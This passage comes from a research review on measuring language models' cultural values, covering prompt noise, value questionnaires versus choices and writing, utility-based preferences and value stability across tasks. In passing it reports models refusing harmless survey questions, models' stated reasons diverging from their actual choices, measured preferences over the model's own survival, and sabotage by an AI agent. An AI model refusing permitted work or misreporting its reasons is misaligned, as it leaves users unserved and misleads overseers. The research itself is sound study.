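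Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the experiment with 12 models, including the Chinese Qwen2.5 and Yi and the Arabic-oriented AceGPT. They used 30 versions of the prompt, ten in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). They also ran one neutral prompt ten times to measure random variation.

The models still leaned Western. All ten that the researchers could place were on the self-expression side, wherever their developers were based, though every question was asked in English. The models' exact positions were much less certain. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, about as far as the average country was from GPT-4o in the study by Tao and colleagues. Qwen2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11.

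For each model m and question q, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed(m, q) + σ_prompt(m, q)) / σ_culture(q)

σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, and σ_prompt is their standard deviation across the 30 prompts. σ_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the spread between models. This was true of 49 of the 117 model–question pairs with enough answers (42%), and the highest ratio was 5.56. GPT-4o was above 1 on six of the ten questions, while GPT-4o mini had a median ratio of zero.

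The count of 49 is probably somewhat high for this definition of signal. Independent sources of noise partly cancel out, so statisticians normally combine them as √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²). If each is 0.6 times the spread between models, adding them gives a ratio of 1.2, while the usual formula gives 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad also ran GPT-4o at its default temperature while varying the prompt, so its σ_prompt already includes some random variation, which is counted again in σ_seed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, they understated the noise by recording σ_seed as zero because they could not vary its seed.

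### Is the spread between models the signal?

The larger problem is the denominator, which is the spread between models. Suppose 12 models rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 to 10, and their averages all lie close to 9, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two noise terms for each model add up to 0.5, the ratio is 1.7 and every model fails. But if no country's average is above 7, the ratings still clearly show that the models are more permissive than any country. The ratio is high because the models agree with one another, and Tao and colleagues reported exactly this kind of shared lean.

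The ratio also depends on which other models are in the study. Adding one model with extreme answers would increase the spread and make the other models look more reliable, even though their answers hadn't changed. The spread between models also includes differences unrelated to culture. For example, a model that always picks the highest number has no noise but still adds to σ_culture.

The spread between models is a sensible baseline for judging noise when the claim is about how models differ from one another. The spread between countries, which Khan and colleagues used, is a better baseline when the claim is that a model resembles Finland more than Jordan. The measure of noise should also match the claim. Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio describes a single answer, but published map positions are averages over several prompts, and these averages vary less than single answers do. Their result is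 therefore a good argument against placing a model on the map with one prompt, but a weaker argument against the claim that models lean Western.

A low ratio for a question doesn't mean that every model answers it reliably. The median ratio for the question about homosexuality was 0.57, partly because several models always gave the highest rating. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to 25 of the other 29 prompts for this question differed from its answer to the first.

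### What the remedies fix

The standard remedy for order effects is to average the model's answers over different orders of the options, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. With k options, k orders are enough to put each answer in every position once, and a scale needs only the original order and its reverse. Research reviewed by Didenko and colleagues found that telling the model the order is random does not work. Averaging makes comparisons between models fairer, but it also hides a preference for answering A, so researchers should report how often the answer changed with the order.

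Using many prompts and repeating each one reduces random noise, but the two are not equally useful. Generalizability theory, which *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies to language models, separates the sources of error and predicts how much each will shrink. In a simple case with n prompts and r runs of each, the error variance of the average is

σ²_prompt / n + σ²_run / (n · r)

Repeating a prompt cannot reduce the error that comes from its wording. If the variance between wordings and the variance between runs are both 1, running one prompt twenty times leaves an error variance of 1.05, while running twenty differently worded prompts once each leaves 0.10. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reduce wording error either, and may not even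 make the answers repeatable. Didenko and colleagues describe a test in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

The formula treats the prompts as a random sample of all reasonable wordings, which they seldom are. Tao and colleagues' ten versions differed only in how they described the respondent, and all were neutral in tone, so averaging over them did not remove any effect of tone. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly argues that collecting more data under one choice, such as a single temperature or scoring method, does not reduce the error that comes from that choice. Researchers have to vary these choices and report how much the result changes.

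Refusals should count as missing answers. If a model refuses a question under all 30 prompts, counting the refusals as identical answers would make the model look perfectly reliable. Filling in the midpoint of the scale is also misleading. AceGPT refused the question about national pride, and when Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the midpoint as an illustration, the model was placed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. They therefore left it off the map, along with Llama 3.1 8B, which refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion every time.

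Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier and harder to compare with human answers. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT sometimes refused the survey's own question about how important God is. With the new wording, the median noise-to-signal ratio for that question was 1.45, the highest of the ten questions. It fell to 0.95 when they returned to the original wording. The new wording also differed from the question that people in the 88 countries on their map had answered.

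## Whether stated values predict choices and writing

Averaging over many wordings can make a value score repeatable, but most people who use such a score want to know how the model will act. If a model rates benevolence far above power, they expect it to favour benevolence when it chooses between two actions or writes advice.

Tests of this expectation often change several things at once. Suppose a researcher compares a model's PVQ ratings with its advice to someone who is thinking of moving a parent into a care home. For the advice, the model writes prose instead of giving numbers, and it responds to one family's situation instead of general portraits of people. If the value profiles from the ratings and the advice disagree, either change could be the cause. Choices differ from ratings in another way, because a model can give two replies the same rating but can pick only one. It therefore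 helps to separate three comparisons: ratings with choices, ratings with free text, and an abstract questionnaire with concrete cases.

### The same situations rated, chosen between and answered

STONIC, in which Chetvergov and colleagues also compared five scorers, uses the same situations for ratings, choices and writing. Its 5,144 situations consist of 3,000 conflicts involving AI systems, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices and the 104 user queries from Value Portrait. Each situation comes with two ready-made responses, or five in Value Portrait. The researchers tested 35 model configurations, 20 instruction-tuned and 15 base. Each configuration rated each response separately on the PVQ's six-point scale, chose between pairs of responses presented in both orders, and wrote a short answer without seeing the ready-made responses.

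The main test is whether a model chose the response it had rated higher. A pair scores 1 if it did, 0 if it did not, and 0.5 if the two ratings were equal. If s_bi is the score of pair i in collection b, and N_b is the number of pairs in that collection, the effect is

Δ = (1/4) Σ_b [(1/N_b) Σ_i s_bi − 0.5]

An effect of 0 means the ratings don't help predict the choices, and 0.5 means they predict every choice. Only 17 configurations, nearly all of them instruction-tuned, gave enough usable answers to calculate the effect. Ten of these met all of the study's criteria, which included giving usable answers to at least 80% of each collection. Their median effect was 0.228, which corresponds to choosing the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting ties as half.

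The other seven of the 17 models also scored above chance in all four collections. They probably fell short because each left between 11% and 67% of its ratings or choices without a usable answer. The rule for ties also makes models look less consistent than they are. If 30% of pairs tied, a perfectly consistent model would score 0.85, and a score of 0.73 would mean that the model chose the higher-rated response in 83% of the remaining pairs. Ratings of concrete responses are therefore a fairly good guide to choices between the same responses.

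This test doesn't involve values, since a model can pick the response it rated higher for any reason. To compare value profiles, the researchers used GPV and ValueLlama to score the values in the responses and in the free answers. They then ranked the ten values for each model and task, and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. The result is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

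| Orders compared | Median ρ | Range | Models above zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 | 14 of 17 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 | 23 of 23 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 | 14 of 18 |
| PVQ and free answers | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 | 8 of 14 |

Ratings have a built-in advantage in matching choices rather than free answers, because the rating and choice profiles use the same responses and ValueLlama scores. If ValueLlama mislabels a security response as conformity, both profiles shift in the same direction. Free answers are new texts with their own scoring errors. ValueLlama also found no value in almost half of them, and no configuration met the study's coverage requirement for comparing profiles, so these correlations are exploratory. With only ten values, the correlation between two random orders has a standard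 deviation of 0.33. A correlation of 0.43 for one model is therefore weak evidence, although it would be surprising for so many models to have positive correlations by chance.

A model can favor different advice depending on whether it is rating responses, comparing them or writing its own. For one query, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. But it preferred a different response in all eight comparisons, and its own answer recommended seeing a divorce lawyer and making a plan to regain control.

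Chetvergov and colleagues also had models choose between their own free answers and the ready-made responses. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answers, with a median of 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the ready-made response) to +1 (always their own). This suggests that the preferences expressed in free answers carry over to choices, even where the value profiles disagree. But the free answers include reasons, while many of the ready-made responses only name an action, so the models may favour the more complete text. Using another model's free answer as the alternative would help distinguish these explanations.

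### Why the PVQ hardly agrees with the free answers

The correlation between the PVQ and the free answers is close to zero in STONIC's detailed results, at 0.037. The average ranks suggest an explanation other than that models express different values in ratings than in writing.

| Value | PVQ | Ratings of responses | Choices | Free answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
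| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Applying the formula to these ranks gives a correlation of 0.15 between the PVQ and the free answers, and 0.10 between the PVQ and the ratings of concrete responses. These figures are rough because the averages cover different numbers of models, from 14 to 34. The PVQ therefore disagrees with other ratings at least as much as with free answers, and the move from rating to writing can't explain that.

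Two other changes can explain the difference. The PVQ asks about general portraits and shares no items with the 5,144 situations. It also relies on Schwartz's assignment of portraits to values, whereas ValueLlama decides which values a response or free answer expresses. For conformity, a model may give a low rating to a portrait of someone who always follows rules, yet endorse a concrete reply that avoids upsetting a colleague. Universalism seldom comes up in a quarrel between friends, so it may have ranked ninth because it had few chances to appear or because ValueLlama missed it. A real shift in priorities may also be part of the explanation, since Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found a similar drop in dilemmas.

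### Questionnaire items show what they measure

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares ratings with writing without needing a judge model, because it scores the Value Portrait replies by how likely a model is to generate them. If S_v is the set of queries with at least one reply labelled with value v, and R_vs is the set of such replies to query s, then

score(v) = (1/|S_v|) Σ_s (1/|R_vs|) Σ_r log P(r | s)

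The study tested eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Value rankings from the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ had an average rank correlation of 0.74. Rankings from the reply probabilities had an average correlation of only 0.31 with the 40-item rankings and 0.28 with the 21-item rankings. These correlations varied widely by model, from 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B to −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the reply probabilities than on the 40-item PVQ. Adjusting for reply length did not remove the gap between the questionnaire and the reply probabilities.

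The proposed explanation is that it is easy to tell what a questionnaire item is testing. Seven of the models judged whether an item measured a given value. Their accuracy score, which accounts for both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.09 for the Value Portrait replies, which also included personality traits. A model that recognises a benevolence item can give it the rating that sounds best, but a request for advice has no such cue. However, some of the Value Portrait labels are probably due to chance, so no model could recognise them.

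The researchers tested this explanation by rewriting the items to make their purpose less obvious. On a personality questionnaire, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation in ratings explained by the trait labels fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. On the PVQ-40, the share fell only from 53% to 43%, with a drop in only five models. But the models still recognised the reworded PVQ items almost as well as the originals, so this was a weak test of the explanation for values.

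Four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models provide better evidence. Instruction tuning raised the share of variation that the value labels explained from 42% to 61% on the original PVQ items, but left it at 45% on the reworded ones. The effect was smaller on the reworded items in all four pairs, but four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

Roles also affected ratings and reply probabilities differently. When seven of the models answered as, for example, an older person or someone on the political left, their PVQ-40 scores shifted in roughly the same direction as real differences between such groups in Europe (average similarity 0.60, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is unrelated). Their reply probabilities also shifted, but in unrelated directions (average similarity −0.03). A role that looks convincing on a questionnaire may therefore have little effect on the values in a model's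 advice.

People's PVQ scores predicted which Value Portrait replies they found similar to their own thoughts, even for people whose data had not contributed to the labels, so the portraits and the replies have something in common. But people rated the replies, whereas the models' results measured how likely they were to write them. Nobody checked whether people's PVQ scores predict the advice they would write.

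### A questionnaire written for models

These studies test whether the order of values within one model stays the same. Someone choosing between models needs to know whether a model that scores higher on, say, caution also behaves more cautiously. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with a questionnaire about behavior typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. If human questionnaires fail because their concepts don't suit models, this one should predict behavior better.

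The 25 models answered 300 items 30 times each. Their answers formed five scales, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These are habits rather than values in Schwartz's sense, but measuring them with ratings relies on the same assumption. The models then replied to 20 ordinary user requests five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 replies on the same five qualities.

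| Scale | Self-ratings and human ratings | Judge models' ratings and human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the low average. Given how reliable those ratings were, perfect self-ratings could have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the scale. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Verbosity is a partial exception, but with only 25 models, its true correlation could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-rated verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (correlation 0.12).

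Some of the 300 items described a scenario and offered four courses of action. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the ordinary rating items for the same tendency (average correlation −0.07), so answers about general statements and concrete cases can differ even within one questionnaire. Judge models' ratings also agreed with self-rated responsiveness much better (0.53) than people's ratings did (0.18), so a study that relied on judge models alone could have concluded that the scale worked.

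Other questionnaires have ranked models in the wrong order. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated much as they do in people. For instance, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47). But models with low sexism scores tended to write reference letters with more gender stereotypes, and models with low racism scores tended to recommend better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Even when two questionnaires agree, their scores therefore still need to be compared with what the model does.

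### Which answers the researcher allows

The size of the gap also depends on whether models may decline to take a side. In *How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap in Language Models*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time. They compared the resulting ranking with one based on the models' choices in the AI dilemmas that STONIC also uses. In some versions the models had to pick a side, and in others they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

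The correlation rose in many models when they could give neutral answers only in direct comparisons of the values. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell close to zero or below in many models.

Forcing a model to choose between two values it treats as equal adds noise to the ranking, and a neutral option removes that noise. But if the model answers neutrally too often, too few comparisons remain to rank the values. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves only 12 comparisons, and a complete order needs at least 15. The correlation of 0.7 therefore applies to the model's clear preferences in cases where it has to act, and does not measure how often it has a clear preference.

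The protocol also affects whether more capable models have higher correlations. They did when only the direct comparisons allowed neutral answers (ρ = 0.58 across 16 models), but not when every answer was a forced choice (ρ = −0.20). The researchers also put each model's stated order of values into its instructions before it answered the dilemmas. If models were merely failing to apply their priorities, this reminder should have raised agreement, but it often lowered it, and did so consistently in Claude models.

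The dilemmas in this study are still hypothetical questions with fixed answers. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* criticises earlier tests for this format, arguing that multiple-choice prompts that mention values miss gaps between values and actions that appear in open dialogue.

### Short answers, long answers and stated reasons

Real advice is often long and can mention many values. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared one-line choices in everyday dilemmas with answers containing 5, 10 or 20 arguments. They tested five small model families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after post-training. For the short answers, a rating system designed for team games estimated the strength of 301 values from the choices, treating the values behind each action as a team. For the long answers, models had to put the arguments for their preferred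 values first. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and the preference for value v was

w(v) = −(average position of the first argument for v, divided by the number of arguments)

If privacy first appears in the third of ten arguments in one answer and the fifth in another, its score is −0.4. A score closer to zero means the value appears earlier.

The short and long answers correlated only weakly. Post-training improved the agreement somewhat, but the order of values still changed with the number of arguments, and answers with 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched those with 5. Part of the mismatch is probably noise, because many of the 301 values must appear in only a few dilemmas. The long answers also differed from ordinary advice, because the model was instructed to rank its arguments. The study shows that a ranking can change with the length of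 the answer, but it doesn't show how values would rank in unprompted advice.

A model's stated reason can also differ from what best explains its choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products described by four qualities, such as safety and effectiveness. From earlier choices they estimated the weight β_f of each quality f, using

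log(p / (1 − p)) = β_0 + Σ_f β_f d_f

where p is the probability of choosing option A and d_f is A's advantage on that quality. The formula predicted 80% of new choices, so the models' choices followed fairly regular priorities. But the quality a model named as most important matched the one with the largest effect in the formula only 61% of the time.

Even 61% may be less impressive than it looks. Often only one or two qualities favour the chosen option, so a model that named one of these at random would be right about half the time or somewhat more, assuming that low, medium and high levels were equally common. A model's past choices predict its next choice better than the reason it gives.

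### People also act against their stated values

People are inconsistent too. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 Americans the 40-item PVQ and a set of questions based on Reddit posts. Each question offered four possible actions that expressed different values. The correlation between PVQ scores and choices was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models.

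These figures suggest that a weak correlation isn't peculiar to models, but they are a poor basis for saying which group is more consistent. They appear to compare average profiles over ten values, so a difference of 0.09 could easily be chance. The result may also depend on which actions were offered. The average choices of people and models correlated at 0.99, and those of any two models at 0.99 or more. The most likely reason for such close agreement is that some actions were more sensible than others. Even people who care a great deal about benevolence would pass over a benevolent but impractical action.

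Research on people also shows that questions about a specific behavior predict it better than questions about broad personality traits. Broad traits seldom correlate with a specific behavior above about 0.20, while people's intentions to do a specific thing correlate with doing it at about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) tested both kinds of question on 11 models. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers about the specific behavior correlated with what the models did at an average of 0.40 across three behaviors: risk-taking in a card game, giving in to social pressure, and honesty about confidence. Answers about broad traits correlated with behavior at 0.07 at most.

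The correlation of 0.40 doesn't show that models can accurately report their own dispositions, because their earlier answers were still in the prompt. In separate conversations, the correlation largely disappeared for giving in to social pressure but remained for honesty. On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues regard this as consistent with research on people, but a user who believed the stated intentions would expect the opposite.

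### How strong a correlation would have to be

Whether 0.2 or 0.4 is enough depends on what the questionnaire is for. If scores and behavior both follow bell curves and correlate at r, the probability that the higher-scoring of two models also shows more of the behavior is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how often the higher-rated of two values within one model also ranks higher in that model's choices or writing.

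| Comparison | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models' self-ratings and human ratings (Contreras) | 0.09 | 53% |
| People's broad traits and a specific behavior | 0.20 | 56% |
| PVQ-40 and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 60% |
| Ratings and free answers in STONIC | 0.43 | 64% |
| People's intentions and the matching behavior | 0.47 | 66% |
| Ratings and choices in STONIC | 0.73 | 76% |
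| Hypothetical questionnaire | 0.90 | 86% |

A correlation of 0.2 can be useful for studying trends across hundreds of people or models. A buyer choosing between two models would probably want at least 0.7, which still puts one pair of models in four in the wrong order. A questionnaire would need a correlation of 0.9 or more to replace a safety test.

Weak prediction of single actions can still add up to good prediction of a general tendency. If a score correlates at r with each of m actions, and the actions correlate with one another at c, its correlation with their average is

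r_m = r √m / √(1 + (m − 1)c)

With r = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the correlation with the average of 20 actions is 0.53. This is a good defence of human questionnaires, which psychologists use to predict broad patterns in people's lives. It does little to defend the questionnaire for models, because Contreras averaged each model's behavior over many replies and still found a correlation of only 0.09.

Models are also easier to observe than people. Even a mediocre questionnaire is useful for studying people, because researchers can't practically follow someone through a thousand decisions. They can easily collect a thousand replies from a model, though, and for ordinary advice those replies are better evidence of how the model will behave than a value score. A questionnaire would be most useful for predicting behavior that is rare or dangerous to provoke, such as sabotage by an AI agent, but researchers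 have the fewest observations of such behavior to check its scores against.

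## Whether a model's values are stable across situations

A questionnaire score can predict a model's behavior only if the values behind it carry over to other situations. A newspaper relies on this if it tests a model with bare questions and then has it draft articles, and so does a company that tests a model as an adviser and then lets it act on its own. Researchers can mean four things when they call a model's values stable, and the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

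### Four kinds of stability

- Repeatability: the model gives the same answer when it gets the same question again.
- Level stability: its score for a value stays the same from one situation to another.
- Ipsative stability: its values keep their order of priority, so if benevolence ranks above security in one situation, it does so in the others.
- Rank-order stability: several models keep their order on one value, so the model that scores highest on benevolence in one situation also does so in the others.

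Psychologists use the last two terms in studies that follow people over years. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, applied them to language models. If s(m, v, c) is the score of model m for value v in situation c, then for two situations c and c′

ipsative stability of m = correlation of s(m, v, c) with s(m, v, c′) across the values v

rank-order stability of v = correlation of s(m, v, c) with s(m, v, c′) across the models m

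With more than two situations, the researcher averages over all pairs of situations. These invented scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, show how one kind of stability can hold while another fails. In this example, every model repeats its answers perfectly.

| Model | Benevolence, family advice | Security, family advice | Benevolence, work advice | Security, work advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
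| A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Models A and B put benevolence first in family advice and security first in work advice, so neither has ipsative stability. But A scores higher than B on both values in both situations, so their order relative to each other is stable. Although model C's scores hardly change, it goes from last to first on benevolence because the other two models' scores fall. Rank-order stability is therefore a property of a group of models, and a model's rank can change even if its own scores do not.

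Kovač and colleagues gave 21 models the 40-item PVQ after a short simulated conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, none of which should affect anyone's values. When the models had no assigned role, ipsative stability was 0.84 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, 0.73 for Qwen 72B, 0.47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 0.17 for its base version. Two studies of people found stability of 0.66 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.59 between 20 and 28. The comparison favours the models because the people were tested years apart, whereas only the conversation topic changed for the models.

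The rank-order results compare characters played by the same model, not different models. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people, and the correlation measures whether, for example, Gandalf stayed more benevolent than the other characters. The best results were 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people, below the human figures of 0.57 and 0.66. Lengthening Mixtral's conversations from 3 messages to 43 made the characters drift towards the same profile, which lowered rank-order stability from 0.42 to about 0.16 but left ipsative stability level. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

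### The case for fixed values

The best-known evidence that models have settled values comes from choices, not questionnaires. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then looked for a set of utilities (numbers that express how much the model favours each outcome) that would explain all the choices at once. In their formula, the utility of outcome x varies around an average μ_x with a standard deviation σ_x, and the probability of choosing x over y is

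P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

If a model answered at random, no such utilities could fit its choices. Random choices among three outcomes form a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) a quarter of the time, whereas the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. As models became more capable, their utilities fitted their choices better and became more alike across models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

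The pattern also held when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, changed the phrasing, capitalisation and option labels, and put unrelated text in front. They concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, and they calculated exchange rates between outcomes. For each good, they fitted a utility curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity, and then found the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. This kind of preference disappeared when Khan and colleagues gave the model a neutral option.

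A model that really prefers x to y should also prefer an improved version of x to y. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 outcomes from the earlier study. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome and compared all seven with 30 fixed alternatives, repeating each comparison 20 times. A set of seven win rates passes if the rate never falls as the outcome gets better.

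| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Within this family, the largest model was not the most coherent, and reasoning made more difference than size. The test is harsh in that a model fails if it drops by a single choice in twenty, but lenient in that a model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time. Language models also wrote the versions and did much of the checking, so whether a version counts as an improvement depends partly on another model's judgment. Even so, the results weaken the claim that coherence simply grows with scale.

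Coherence also doesn't show that a model's values are stable across situations. A model could have one consistent set of preferences when it answers bare questions and a different consistent set when it writes for a newspaper. Putting unrelated text before a question doesn't test for this, because the model's task stays the same.

### The same choice inside a different task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the same choices in different tasks: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. They named the task in one line before the options, and in a line after them told the model to reason within that task before answering A or B. They collected more than 1.2 million choices in two experiments. One experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method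 with 50 outcomes, covering human lives, money, animals, the powers of AI, world events and the model's own survival.

The order of the 50 outcomes was much the same in every task, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, partly because the list runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which any sensible order puts far apart. The order was less stable within a single subject. For outcomes about human life, the average correlation was 0.88, and Qwen3 30B's correlation fell to 0.42 between its two least similar tasks. Overall, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

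For the exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's in each task c:

shift(x, y) = max_c |μ_x(c) / μ_y(c)| / min_c |μ_x(c) / μ_y(c)|

The models' median shifts averaged 2.47, so for a typical pair of outcomes the highest rate was about two and a half times the lowest. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest median (1.69) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the largest (3.68). For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it wrote a school essay, in two when it wrote a video script, and in none for the other three tasks.

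The figure of 2.47 is based on the gap between the highest and lowest of five rates, which tends to widen as a study adds tasks. Between two tasks, the typical shift was only a factor of 1.55. Rates also vary greatly when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero, which probably explains why some pairs shifted more than a hundredfold. But with a gain of $1 million or $100 million as the denominator, the rate for human life still shifted by a factor of about 1.9. The rates are ratios of utilities rather than of lives, so a modest shift can mean a large change in the number of lives a model would trade. For example, if utility follows ln N, it takes 100 lives to double the utility of 10.

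The other experiment compared changing the task with rewording the prompt. The models chose between 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or is more democratic. Llama 3.3 70B's choices differed significantly between tasks in 37% of comparisons, between paraphrases in 10%, and between temperatures in 5%, the last being about the rate expected by chance. A preference that survives rewording may therefore still change with the task. The bare question was not neutral, because all five models leaned more towards richer countries (the Global North) there than they did on average over the five tasks. In the video script, they leaned towards those countries less than average.

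These shifts need not be changes in what a model values. A ghostwriter will argue differently in a school essay than in a Reddit post, and we wouldn't conclude that her priorities had changed. The models may likewise have produced what such a text would normally contain. Trhlik and colleagues accept that their experiment can't separate the two explanations. The distinction hardly matters for a newspaper, which publishes the text either way, but it matters a great deal for the claim that GPT-4o has a certain exchange rate between lives.

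### Conflicts, roles and pressure

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues changed the situation more drastically by giving ten models value dilemmas. Their framework, CFProbe, has 36 scenarios from public, professional and private life, with several versions of each. Benevolence, tradition and self-direction scored higher in the dilemmas than on the questionnaire, while universalism, conformity and power scored lower. Tradition rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.78 points, and self-direction rose in eight, by an average of 0.65 across all ten. Conformity fell by 0.99 and power by 0.38, each in nine models.

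The researchers interpret this as a move from abstract ideals to practical priorities. That explanation fits the result for universalism, but tradition is hardly more practical than conformity, its neighbour on Schwartz's circle. Scenarios in which a custom is at stake could raise the score for tradition without any change in the model. Some of the shift may also come from the judge model, as noted earlier.

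In another version, the researchers told the models that delay would lead to disaster and that they had to choose one value at the expense of the other. Security rose in all ten models, by 0.58, and hedonism fell in all ten, by 0.47. Tradition fell by 0.54, which cancelled most of its earlier gain. Achievement and conformity rose. When the researchers made the pressure milder or stronger for one model, the pattern of shifts stayed similar (an average correlation of 0.84), so the pattern doesn't depend on one wording.

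Models also changed their priorities on request. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the model argued for it in an assigned role, lower with no role, and lowest when it argued for the other side. When told to be governed by a single value, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max put that value first in all 20 tests, including for power and hedonism. These changes show obedience more than instability. A model that couldn't argue a security official's case would be a poor drafting tool, and Kovač and colleagues also distinguish changes a user asks for from changes caused by an irrelevant topic.

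When the researchers invited the models to criticise each value, the models defended some values more than others. The judge rated the replies from −2 (critical) to +2 (supportive). Universalism averaged +0.79 and self-direction +0.57, and neither went below zero in any model. Benevolence (+0.24) and security (+0.03) stayed at or above zero in half of the models. Every model's replies were critical of the other six values. However, self-direction lost priority under pressure even though the models had defended it, while achievement, which they readily criticised, gained priority.

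### Levels that move and a ranking that mostly holds

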